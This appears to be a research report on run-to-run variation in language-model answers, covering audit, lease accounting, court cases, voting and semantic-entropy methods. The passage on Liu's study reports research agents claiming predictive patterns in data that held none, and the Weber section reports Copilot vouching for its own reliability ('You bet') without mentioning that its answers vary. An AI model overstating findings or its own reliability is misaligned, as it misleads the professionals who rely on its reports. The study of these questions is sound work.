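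The same page gives a 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS a score of 100%. In a later experiment, reported in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), that model ran locally at temperature zero and changed its decision on seven of 50 invented transaction alerts. An earlier abstract of the paper claimed that models of 7 to 20 billion parameters were fully deterministic. The current version omits this claim and cautions that model family, prompts, software and provider settings all varied together.

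GPT-OSS has two other features that might have contributed. It is a reasoning model, the kind that Yuan and colleagues found least stable. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such models varied at least as much as ordinary ones when the batch changed. The evidence is thin. The first comparison produced four distinct answers for mixture-of-experts and two for ordinary models, but repeating it produced only two and one.

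The way the server ran GPT-OSS is therefore a more likely explanation than the model's size, although nobody seems to have rerun the original tasks on a server built to give repeatable answers. A firm that needs repeatable output would learn more from testing a model on its own server than from the model's parameter count.

### When model scores become research data

Finance researchers often have a model score thousands of documents, for example for optimism, and then use a regression to test whether the scores go with something else, such as share returns. If they run the model once, the scores contain some random error, which tends to make the relationship look weaker than it is. In the simplest case, with one explanatory variable and errors unrelated to anything else, the estimated coefficient will on average be close to

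$$\hat{\beta} \approx \beta \times \frac{V}{V + E/k}$$

where *β* is the true coefficient, *V* is the variance of the true scores between documents, *E* is the variance between runs on the same document, and *k* is the number of runs averaged. If *E* is a quarter of *V*, a true coefficient of 1.00 will come out at about 0.80 with one run and 0.95 with five. A weak relationship could therefore be statistically significant with one set of runs and not with another.

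Wang and Wang's simulation suggests that this danger is often small. They created data in which the length of a model's summaries had a small, known effect on an outcome, then replaced the lengths with those from other runs. The regressions were correct about statistical significance 97.35% of the time, and a significant effect almost never had the wrong sign.

Wang and Wang conclude that there is little risk of "G-hacking", their term for running a model many times and reporting only the favourable results. Their simulation does not fully support this conclusion, because it picked runs at random, whereas a G-hacker would pick the most favourable one. The simulation also tested only the length of summaries, and a model's judgements of risk or tone might vary more.

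Changing the model can affect results much more than repeating the run. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 13 measures for each of 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was only 0.52. Precise instructions did not help, and the correlation fell to 0.23 when the models had to count specific words, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text. Ordinary software with a fixed word list would give the same ratio every time.

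For some measures, the choice of model changed the sign or significance of their relationship with share returns. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* reports a similar problem in labour economics. When a different model rated how exposed jobs are to AI, one county-level estimate went from significantly negative to insignificantly positive. Researchers who only repeated the request to a single model would not have found either problem.

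### Agents that reach the same decision by different routes

An auditor who follows a colleague's work needs to see the steps as well as the conclusion. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared both across repeated runs. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented cases three times. Half the cases involved suspicious transactions, and half involved errors in financial data. The agents could look up records and check customers before deciding what to do.

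On average, 94% to 95% of the runs on a case gave its most common decision. A case with a two-to-one split scores 67%, so an average of 95% corresponds to the decision changing between runs on roughly 15% of cases. The agent's sequence of look-ups, including its inputs and the results, matched in only 45% to 52% of runs.

Some of these differences were harmless changes in wording, but others changed the evidence the model found. For example, Sonnet searched for earlier fixes to a data error. In one run, the wording of its search returned nothing, while in the other two it found an entry recording 50 similar cases that staff had escalated. Sonnet decided to escalate in all three runs. A reviewer who read only the decision would not know that one run had found no precedent for it.

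Records can match across runs and still be incomplete. Khatchadourian took 48 runs whose steps matched perfectly and deleted the first recorded step wherever there was one, and the runs still matched perfectly. An audit file that always omitted the same step would look just as consistent.

Longer research tasks leave the model more to decide. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and asked whether they could build a forecast that would beat the historical average. On the 80 data sets with the strongest real pattern, GPT-6.1 Terra claimed success 84% of the time in the first run and 71% in a second run with the same instructions, so it must have changed its conclusion on at least ten of them. OpenAI may have updated the model between the runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate rose only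 from 57% to 59%, but some of its individual conclusions may still have changed.

Liu's instructions did not say how much evidence the agents needed. When the data contained no real pattern, the agents reported one in 16% to 44% of the data sets, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test. Adding one sentence that set a 5% significance level cut the false reports from Sol, Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 to between 0% and 3%. But all three also missed more real patterns, and Opus detected only 45% of the strongest ones, down from 74%.

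### A lease close to the line

Accounting rules often set the threshold, but the model's estimate can still fall on either side of it. Under US rules, a company that leases a machine must decide whether the lease is a finance lease, which resembles a purchase, or an operating lease, which resembles renting. The choice affects when the company records the cost. Companies commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if the present value of the payments is at least 90% of the machine's fair value.

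Suppose the payments are worth $90,000 today, no other test applies, and a model estimates the machine's fair value from sales documents. In one run it estimates $99,000. The payments are 90.9% of that, so the lease is a finance lease. In the next run it estimates $101,000. The payments are now 89.1% of fair value, so the lease is an operating lease. The two estimates differ by 2%, about as much as two of GPT-4o's earnings forecasts differed in Wang and Wang's test.

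The risk depends on how close the model's typical estimate is to $100,000, where the classification changes. The table assumes the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,800, which would produce an average difference of about 2% between runs.

| Model's average estimate | Chance that two runs classify the lease differently |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% |
| $101,000 | 41% |
| $102,000 | 23% |
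| $105,000 | 0.5% |

The same variation has almost no effect on how one lease is classified but makes another's classification no more reliable than a coin toss, so an auditor could not use a single consistency score for the model to decide which leases to check. Khatchadourian and Franco count two figures as matching if they differ by no more than 5%, a tolerance they base on materiality, the size at which an error could influence a reader of the accounts. By that standard, $99,000 and $101,000 match, even though they lead to opposite classifications.

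If an audit team sets its materiality threshold at $1 million and the model estimates an error in the accounts at $980,000 in one run and $1,020,000 in the next, the team might let the error stand after the first run and insist on a correction after the second.

Averaging five runs would make the classification more repeatable for most leases. If the estimates averaged $102,000, the chance of two results giving different classifications would fall from 23% for single runs to about 1% for five-run averages. If they averaged exactly $100,000, it would stay at 50%. If the machine were worth $99,000 but the estimates averaged $102,000, using five-run averages would only make the wrong classification more repeatable.

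A reviewer who sees 89.1%, and not just the classification "operating lease", can tell that the lease is close to the threshold and check the fair value by other means. A firm could therefore reduce the risk by having the model report its estimate and doing the division in a spreadsheet.

### What nobody has tested yet

None of these studies used real audit files or audit firms' own tools. Wang and Wang used public documents, Khatchadourian tested agents on invented cases, and Liu simulated the returns. A real file may contain contracts, emails, scanned invoices and spreadsheets that contradict one another, and a firm's tool may add its own instructions and searches.

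A useful test would run the same client files through a firm's tool many times and count how often the conclusion changed and how often the supporting evidence did. The runs would also need to be repeated months later, when an inspector might rerun the files. In the test on medical-device documents, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt a consistent label across all five runs within each of two days. Between the two days, the label changed for one prompt through one of Google's services and for two prompts through another, although the model's listed name stayed the same.

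## What professionals expect, and whether they notice variation

Some professionals expect a language model to give the same answer when asked the same question again. One federal judge described his surprise when it did not, and a New York court counted it against Microsoft's Copilot that it gave three slightly different totals. But neither case shows that this expectation came from years of using older software, and it is only one of several reasons someone might miss variation. Most users see one answer at a time and may not have time to ask again.

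### The argument from older software

In National Law Review, the researcher behind the 12,000-run legal study argues against expecting repeatable answers from AI, but calls the expectation understandable. A calculator answers 4 every time someone types 2+2. AI is also software, so it seems that it should treat identical inputs identically, unlike a person, whose decisions may shift with tiredness or the time of day. The researcher adds that many practitioners have not yet adjusted how they work to allow for variation.

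The research the article cites on legal consistency measures how much human judges differ in asylum and sentencing decisions. It does not measure what lawyers expect of software, and the article did not survey lawyers.

In the early 2000s, the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and colleagues gave the name "perfect automation schema" to a related belief, that machines hardly ever make mistakes. In experiments they published in 2003, participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong.

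It is uncertain how widely people hold this belief. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, describe earlier research as supporting the idea and more recent research as contradicting it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, conclude that trust guides how far people rely on machines but does not completely determine it. For example, a doctor could trust a model and still look up every dose.

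Expecting a machine to be right is also different from expecting it to repeat itself. When only one answer is correct, anyone who believes a tool is always right must also believe it gives the same answer each time. But an auditor can expect a client's spreadsheet to return the same total every time and still suspect that the total is wrong.

The 2003 experiments suggest that expecting repeatability could make professionals either less or more likely to notice variation, depending on whether they ask a question more than once. A lawyer who is sure that a model will repeat itself has no reason to ask twice, and so is less likely to see a second answer. But if that lawyer does ask again and gets a different answer, it should surprise them more than it would a colleague who expected answers to vary.

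### Questions from users and warnings to auditors

The European Patent Office (EPO) runs the Legal Interactive Platform, which uses a language model. Its help page *Why don’t I get the same answer to the same prompt* explains that such models use statistical methods instead of fixed rules, so their responses are not entirely predictable. The EPO presumably wrote the page because users had asked the question or staff thought they would, which suggests that some users repeat a prompt, notice a different answer and want an explanation.

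A software engineer who blogs as gilnoh reports hearing the same complaint from customers, who ask why a system "decides differently" when the input has not changed. The engineer compares older software to a marble run, in which someone can find a bent rail and straighten it. The engineer compares a language model to a pair of sheepdogs, which can do far more than a marble but misbehave in ways nobody predicted.

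Some of these complaints may concern requests that were similar but not identical. The engineer thinks users' frustration comes mostly from such requests. A customer-service system might give a ski shop's opening hours correctly 99 times, then advise the next customer to phone and check. The shop's owner would see these as the same question, but the wording of the requests may have differed.

Advisers to auditors have given the most explicit description of a profession used to repeatable processes. In Accounting Today's *Auditors, management prepare for AI impact on financial data*, Ryan Hittner of the accounting firm Deloitte explains that auditors are used to consistent steps and results, which they can review and test. AI is hard to test because it can produce very different outputs from the same prompt. The Center for Audit Quality gave its members a similar warning in 2024. It had found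 in a survey that one in three audit partners saw companies in their main industry using, or planning to use, AI in financial reporting.

Both warnings are mostly about AI that an auditor finds in a client's business, such as a system that classifies invoices. They show that senior people in the profession know about variation and think their colleagues need to hear about it, but not how many auditors are unaware of it or whether auditors overlook it in their own tools. Complaints from users have the opposite bias, because they come only from people who noticed the variation.

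### Three totals from Copilot

In *Matter of Weber*, a New York court decision published in October 2024, a trust's beneficiary accused the trustee of keeping a property in the Bahamas too long. The beneficiary's expert witness, Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if the trustee had sold in 2004 and put $250,000 into a Vanguard index fund. Ranson had used Copilot to cross-check his figures, but he could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its answers.

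The court itself ran the same Copilot query on three court computers, asking what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The highest was about 0.3% above the lowest, a difference that would result from assuming growth of 8.66% a year instead of 8.64%.

Judge Jonathan Schopf accepted that these differences were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence into question. His concern was reasonable for this kind of question, because the fund's past returns are fixed and at most one of the three totals can be right under any one set of assumptions about fees and dividends. A spreadsheet with the same inputs would have given the same total on all three machines. However, the experiment was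 a loose test of run-to-run variation, because the opinion does not establish that the three computers had the same version of Copilot or that Copilot used the same data each time.

Schopf had already rejected Ranson's calculations for other reasons, so the variation did not decide the case. The calculations began in 2004, although the trust did not own the property until 2008, and they left out the $485,000 from the property's sale in 2022. Schopf also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that a court should then conduct a Frye hearing, which examines whether the relevant field generally accepts a method.

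The court also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. Copilot replied "You bet" and recommended consulting experts on critical matters. None of its replies in the opinion mentions that another computer might return a different total, so a user who asked Copilot the same questions would not have learned that its answers can vary.

In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, law professor Goldman argues that the court needed no special rule for AI. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to disclose the spreadsheet so that the other side can check the numbers, and an expert who asks a chatbot should disclose the queries for the same reason. That seems right, but the queries are less useful for checking the numbers. Recalculating a spreadsheet should give the expert's total, while the court found in its own experiment that repeating a query may give a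 different figure.

*Weber* is good evidence that a court expected a calculation to give the same result each time. But people expect the same of sums done on paper, so the expectation may come from arithmetic rather than from software. The opinion doesn't record whether Ranson repeated his query or what he would have expected if he had.

### A judge who asked twice

Judge Kevin Newsom first wrote about language models in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a case about a trampoline that the Eleventh Circuit decided in May 2024. He asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether the trampoline counted as landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it did, and Bard was more equivocal. The court did not need either answer, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that his work included no recreational equipment.

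Newsom recognised in that opinion that a single answer could mislead, because models predict based on probability. He suggested that a researcher might ask the same question many times and report how often the model answered that a trampoline was landscaping.

Variation still surprised Newsom a few months later. In September, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided *United States v. Deleon*, in which a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier. Sentencing rules call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom asked Claude for the ordinary meaning of that phrase and then, as a precaution, asked again. The second answer was shorter and gave fewer examples, but its substance was nearly identical. Newsom wrote that the difference "rocked me back on my heels a little bit". He worried that Claude might have no accurate prediction of the phrase's ordinary meaning.

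He compared Claude with a printed dictionary, whose definitions do not change within a few seconds. His expectation of repeatable answers therefore seems to have come from reference books rather than rule-based software. He still had this expectation after writing in *Snell* that models work by probability, so a person can apparently understand that answers may vary and still be unprepared when they do.

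In his first comparison, Newsom asked Claude the second question in the same chat as the first, and he acknowledged in a footnote that Claude may have taken the earlier exchange into account. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, opening a new chat every time. By his reading, all three consistently described restraint as the use of tangible force, either through bodily contact or with an object. The answers differed mainly in length, phrasing and examples.

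This persuaded Newsom that the variation was "a feature, not a bug". If he could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase meant, he reasoned, their wording would differ too, but their answers would share a common core, and that core is the ordinary meaning. (The court upheld the longer sentence because its earlier decisions required this. Newsom agreed that they did but thought those decisions were wrong.)

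The comparison with a survey has a weakness, because a higher temperature would have made the answers more varied without any change in how Americans speak. Newsom could not adjust the temperature on the free chat pages.

The differences in the examples could also matter more than Newsom allowed. At least three of Claude's ten definitions list blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, and at least three do not. In a 2006 case that another judge discusses in *Deleon*, robbers pointed guns at their victims, told them not to move and blocked one victim's path. A judge deciding that case who asked Claude once might or might not get a definition that mentions blocking a path. The lists are only illustrative, so an act they leave out could still count as restraint. But Newsom never asked the models whether Deleon had restrained the cashier, so his thirty definitions cannot show whether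 their answers to that question would have varied.

Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, measured GPT-4 Turbo's uncertainty without asking repeatedly, by reading the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. In half of the eight federal appeals cases, the model disagreed with the court on whether a legal text was ambiguous, but eight cases are too few to establish a rate. An ordinary chat page does not show these probabilities, so most judges who wanted to see a model's uncertainty would have to ask again, as Newsom did.

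### Describing a model as a machine

An experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found signs that describing AI as a machine makes people less willing to accept flawed answers. This is some evidence against the idea that thinking of AI as a machine makes people less careful.

In August 2025, 604 US adults without a computing background took part in a study. Some watched a short video that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and others watched no video. All of them then answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each question, they read a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of these responses contradicted themselves. In one, Theta stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port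 Royal, then described a complete ban on diving there.

The table shows how often participants chose the same answer as Theta.

| | Response did not contradict itself | Response contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 85% | 62% |
| Those who watched the machine video | 87% | 57% |

Each question had two possible answers, so someone who ignored Theta and guessed would match it about half the time. Participants who had watched the machine video therefore came close to ignoring the contradictory responses. Across all eight questions, however, the video made no clear difference, and each group agreed with Theta between 74% and 77% of the time.

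This complicates but doesn't refute the claim that a software mindset makes people overlook variation. In this experiment, a response is "inconsistent" if it contradicts itself, which a careful reader can see. More cautious people would notice run-to-run variation only if they asked again, but the researchers had prepared all of Theta's responses in advance.

The machine in the video was also unlike a tax calculator. The video explained how a model generates text, and people who have just learned this may have good reason to be more sceptical. The tool video, which described the tasks that models suit, may be closer to how professionals think about their software. In an earlier experiment with 470 people, those who watched the tool video trusted the output of language models more than those who watched the companion video (4.8 versus 4.3 on a seven-point scale). But in the later experiment,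 the tool video did not make people agree with Theta more often.

### How people check for mistakes

People who check AI output for mistakes might also notice that it varies. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% thought it never does. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about whether they check the results, 75% said they did so at least some of the time.

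The methods they described would rarely reveal run-to-run variation, because looking up a fact can show that an answer is wrong but not that the next answer would have been different. A quarter compared the answer with other sources, commonly search engines and websites. A few compared several AI tools, and some consulted a human expert. Kelley and colleagues do not mention anyone asking the same tool the same question again.

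About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this approach could fail when the errors are hard to spot. It would also have failed in the appeals test, where even opposite answers from the same model looked legally sound.

People can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing that its answers vary. The survey asked about five kinds of mistake, including wrong facts, invented things and typing errors, but not about different answers to the same request. Elsewhere in the survey, people marked which phrases in sample explanations of AI they found helpful, and they responded particularly unfavourably to text about inconsistent results. They may have found the idea new and unwelcome, or already known about it and resented it.

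These respondents were members of the public. Some mentioned their jobs, including one whose employer's AI policy required staff to check every response, but the survey did not report separately on lawyers, auditors or clinicians. To learn what professionals expect, researchers would need to ask them whether a second run would reach the same conclusion, and whether they had ever tried one. Neither Kelley and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues asked this.

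### Other reasons people miss variation

People may miss variation simply because a chat page normally shows only one answer. A new graduate who has never used a legal database sees the same page as a partner who has used one for thirty years. If the single answer is the main reason, experience with older software should make little difference, and showing several answers together, as some experiments have done, should help both of them notice variation.

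Lack of time is another obstacle. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents did not check results because the point of using AI was to be quick, and checking was "an extra step". Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey in which knowledge workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically about AI output. Sending a request again takes seconds, but comparing two long memos could take an hour. The *Weber* court could compare its three totals at a glance. If lack of time stops professionals from asking again, they would presumably repeat questions with short answers, such as a drug dose, much more often than requests for long documents.

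Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, could have the same result. Fluent, confident text probably strengthens this bias. In the antibiotic test, for instance, ChatGPT gave widely different doses with no mention of uncertainty.

A person can have automation bias without expecting repeatability, and vice versa. A tired doctor may accept a model's first answer despite knowing that its answers vary, while an auditor who wrongly believes that they never vary may still check each one against the contract, which would catch many errors. The people who told Kelley and colleagues that they trusted AI too much to check it gave reasons related to accuracy. One trusted it because it could draw on the whole internet.

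People also rarely ask each other the same question twice. A doctor who consults a cardiologist does not ask again five minutes later to see whether the advice has changed. Someone who thinks of a model as a knowledgeable colleague may therefore be as unlikely to ask twice as someone who thinks of it as a calculator. Even if most people ask a model only once, that would not show that they learned the habit from software.

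Even people who ask a model the same question more than once can miss variation if they keep poor records. Ranson could not have fairly compared his Copilot result with a later one, because he no longer knew what he had asked. Two colleagues who ask a model the same question on different days will notice a difference only if they compare answers.

### Separating the effect of past software use

None of these studies isolates the effect of having used rule-based software. Chen and colleagues changed how people thought about language models, but they did not compare people with different experience of older tools or observe whether anyone asked a question twice. Kelley and colleagues measured familiarity with generative AI itself. People who were very familiar with it had 2.6 times the odds of believing that it often makes mistakes, compared with people who were not familiar with it at all.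 If experience with AI teaches people to expect mistakes, it might also teach them to expect variation, and any habit left over from older software could fade.

To test whether using repeatable software leads auditors to expect repeatable answers from a language model, researchers could randomly assign auditors to practise on a tool that always repeats its answers or on one whose answers visibly vary. Both groups would then use the same language model, with the same time limit and a button for rerunning a request. The researchers would record what each auditor expected a second run to return, how often each one pressed the button, and whether those shown a changed conclusion noticed the change. Comparing experienced auditors with new graduates could not settle this, because the two groups also differ in workload, seniority and how much they use AI.

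This experiment might underestimate the effect, because an hour of practice cannot reproduce twenty years of habit. But if auditors who had practised on the repeatable tool were more confident of getting the same answer and pressed the button less often, that would be direct evidence for the claim. If hardly anyone in either group pressed it, the cause would more likely be something both groups shared, such as the time limit or the single answer on the screen.

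## What agreement across repeated runs can show

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how steady its answer is. A few runs are enough to show that an answer changes often, but it takes dozens to show that one changes rarely. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model repeats many of its mistakes and other models often make the same ones.

### The chance of noticing a different answer

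Suppose a model concludes that a non-compete clause is unenforceable in 90% of runs and enforceable in the other 10%. Two lawyers who each ask once will get opposite conclusions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A lawyer who asks three times will get three matching answers 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and will then probably think the answer is stable.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the less common answer at least once, the lawyer must ask until the chance of having seen only the usual answer falls to 5%. If *p* is the share of runs that give the usual answer, the number of runs *n* must satisfy

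$$p^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

For *p* = 0.9 this gives 28.4, so the lawyer needs 29 runs.

| Share of runs with the usual answer | Two people who ask once each disagree | Three runs all agree | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 37% | 9 |
| 80% | 32% | 52% | 14 |
| 90% | 18% | 73% | 29 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 86% | 59 |
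| 99% | 2% | 97% | 299 |

A model can give the same answer many times in a row and still vary between runs. One that gives a different answer in 26% of runs would still give its usual answer ten times in a row about 5% of the time. So after ten matching answers, the next user might still have a one-in-four chance of getting a different one.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, meaning that one run's answer doesn't affect another's, and that the 90% stays the same throughout. Asking again in the same chat breaks the assumption of independence, because the model reads its earlier answer first. A service that returns stored answers to repeated questions would break it too, which is partly why Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) avoided commercial models in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*. At temperature zero, where much of the variation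 depends on how busy the server is, ten requests sent in the same minute may match more often than ten sent over a week. In all these cases the lawyer would need more runs than the table suggests.

The 90% agreement rate is also an average, so it may not apply to a particular question. A model could reach 90% by answering 80 questions out of 100 the same way every time and choosing at random between two answers on the other 20. Two lawyers who each asked it all 100 questions would, on average, get different answers to 10% of them overall, but to half of those 20.

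### Taking the majority answer

A user can also combine several runs by taking the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability *a*. The majority of five runs is right if at least three of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} a^k (1-a)^{5-k}$$

If *a* is 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, and the majority is right about 84% of the time. If *a* is 0.4, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than a single run. With 21 runs, the two figures become 97% and 17%. The French mathematician Condorcet published this reasoning about juries in 1785.

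Voting became popular with language-model researchers after Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named it self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model work through each problem step by step 40 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and kept the most common final answer. One problem asked for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When the model always chose the most likely token, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two of the random runs reached the right answer, 25, through different steps.

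Voting raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. PaLM is long obsolete, but the method is still used.

Wang and colleagues hypothesised that voting suits arithmetic because mistakes can lead to many different wrong numbers, while correct working always leads to the same answer. If the model is right in 40% of runs, as before, but its wrong answers are split evenly among three alternatives, the most common of five answers is right 51% of the time (with ties settled at random). With only one wrong alternative, the figure is 32%. Many professional questions have only one wrong answer, such as whether a lease is a finance lease or an operating lease.

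Voting also raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others within the same test. If a model is right in 70% of runs on half the questions and 40% on the other half, its average score on a single run is 55%. A vote among five runs raises the average to 58%.

Recent results look more like that than like PaLM's gain. In the contract test, a vote among three runs changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and on financial news it helped one model and harmed another. *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* tried voting when screening people for cognitive impairment from their speech. At temperature zero, voting left one model's F1 score unchanged on the development data and lowered two others' by 0.03. On the final test data, it raised two models' scores, by 0.005 and 0.05, and lowered the third's by 0.01. A clinic relying on the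 development data would therefore have decided against using voting with a model whose test score voting improved.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A vote needs answers that software can match, such as a number or the letter of an option, but ten written explanations may all use different words. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they were. They used a language model to check whether two answers implied each other, given the question, and put those that did in the same group. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other when the question asks for the capital of France.

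Semantic entropy applies the measure of disagreement from the test of choices between two treatments to these groups. In its simplest version, *p* is the share of answers in each group:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a lawyer asks a language model ten times whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. It answers no nine times, six because the restriction lasts too long and three because the employee received nothing in exchange, and yes once. Grouped by meaning, the answers have an entropy of 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230, or about 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. (This is 1.30 in bits, the unit in that test.) Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0 nats, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30. If the lawyer grouped the answers only by conclusion, they would split nine to one and score 0.33.

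Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, life-science questions and other short-answer tasks, with ten answers per question. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen half the time by chance. With semantic entropy, it happened 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. With an entropy score that ignored meaning and treated each wording as different, it happened 69% of the time. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now several generations old.

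Radiology researchers have since applied the idea to newer models. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* collected 15 answers to each question about an image from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and had the model that wrote the answers group those that meant the same. A model that confuses two diagnoses might also group them together. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* avoided the grouping step by giving models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro five options to choose from. It ran each case 20 times and rescaled the entropy so that 1 means complete agreement and 0 means an even spread over all five options. On that scale, a split of six, three and one scores 0.44.

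How answers should be grouped depends on what they will be used for. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service had launched, and some answers gave only the year while others gave the exact day. Their method put these in separate groups and wrongly marked the model as uncertain. The exact day hardly matters in a company history, but it could determine whether a lawsuit was filed in time.

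The method is designed to detect wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. Asking repeatedly exposes this kind of error well. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not help when a model has learned a mistake and repeats it.

### Whether agreement means the answer is right

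Pinhanez and colleagues measured how common repeated mistakes are. They gave 26 models a general-knowledge test, a medical licensing exam or both, and asked each multiple-choice question ten times. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives some of their results at a temperature of 0.3.

| Model | Test | Questions answered consistently | Consistent answers that were right |
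|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama3 | Medical exam | 96% | 75% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | Medical exam | 88% | 74% |
| BioMistral 7B | Medical exam | 75% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | General knowledge | 53% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | General knowledge | 96% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 98% | 81% |

MedLlama3, which its developers had trained further on medical material, was wrong on about 26% of the exam questions. It gave the same wrong answer at least nine times on 24% of the questions and varied on the other 2%. A doctor who relied on changed answers to spot errors would have missed more than nine in ten of them.

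Raising the temperature made agreement a better sign of a right answer on the general-knowledge test. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B answered only 11% of the questions consistently, but 94% of those answers were right. On the medical exam, raising the temperature often didn't have this effect. When it rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of BioMistral's consistent answers that were right fell from 34% to 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options.

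Most of these models are small, so their results might not apply well to the ones professionals use. However, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports stable errors in larger models too. In this study, 53 participants in a graduate course sent graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems to models from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 times each at a temperature of 1.

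On the science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall. At least 80% of runs agreed for 77% of the results, and the error rate for those was 48%, only about four percentage points lower. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was told to reason step by step, its error rate was 42% overall and 28% when at least 80% of runs agreed, a difference of 14 points.

These questions are much harder than most office work, and Ding thinks a few have wrong or ambiguous official answers. But for 28% of the science questions, every participant who asked GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer that hardly varied, even though they worded their prompts differently.

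Some of the agreement depended more on the order of the answer options than on the content of the question. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across the different orders on only 56% of them. A user who repeated the identical question 50 times would have seen a steady answer and missed this effect.

Agreement was more useful on the mathematics problems, at least for the smaller models. This fits the earlier point about scattered mistakes, since the answer could be any whole number up to 999. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* also found agreement useful in votes among five runs on 7,200 medical questions with four options. The five runs gave an average of 2.25 different answers when the vote was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. But all five runs agreed in only 15.3% of the votes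 that were right, so a clinic that accepted only unanimous answers would have rejected about 85% of the correct ones.

Extra runs cannot remove errors that a model makes every time. Suppose a model is always right on 60 questions out of 100, always wrong on 15, and equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer on the remaining 25. Its accuracy on a single run is 72.5%. If a user asks each question five times and keeps only the unanimous answers, about 79% of those will be right. With a thousand runs per question, the figure would be 80%, because the 15 stable errors would still be unanimous. The five runs do identify most of the 25 questions on which the model is effectively guessing.

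### Asking a second model

A different model can expose a stable error, provided that it does not make the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. If one model does so at a rate of *x* and the other at a rate of *y*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both are wrong is

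$$xy + r\sqrt{xy(1-x)(1-y)}$$

For example, two models might be wrong on 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent (*r* = 0), both are wrong on 0.5% of the claims, and the weaker model exposes nine in ten of the stronger one's mistakes. At a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 2.5%, and the weaker model exposes only about half of the stronger one's mistakes. If the weaker model also makes every mistake the stronger one makes, both are wrong on 5%, and the weaker model exposes none of them.

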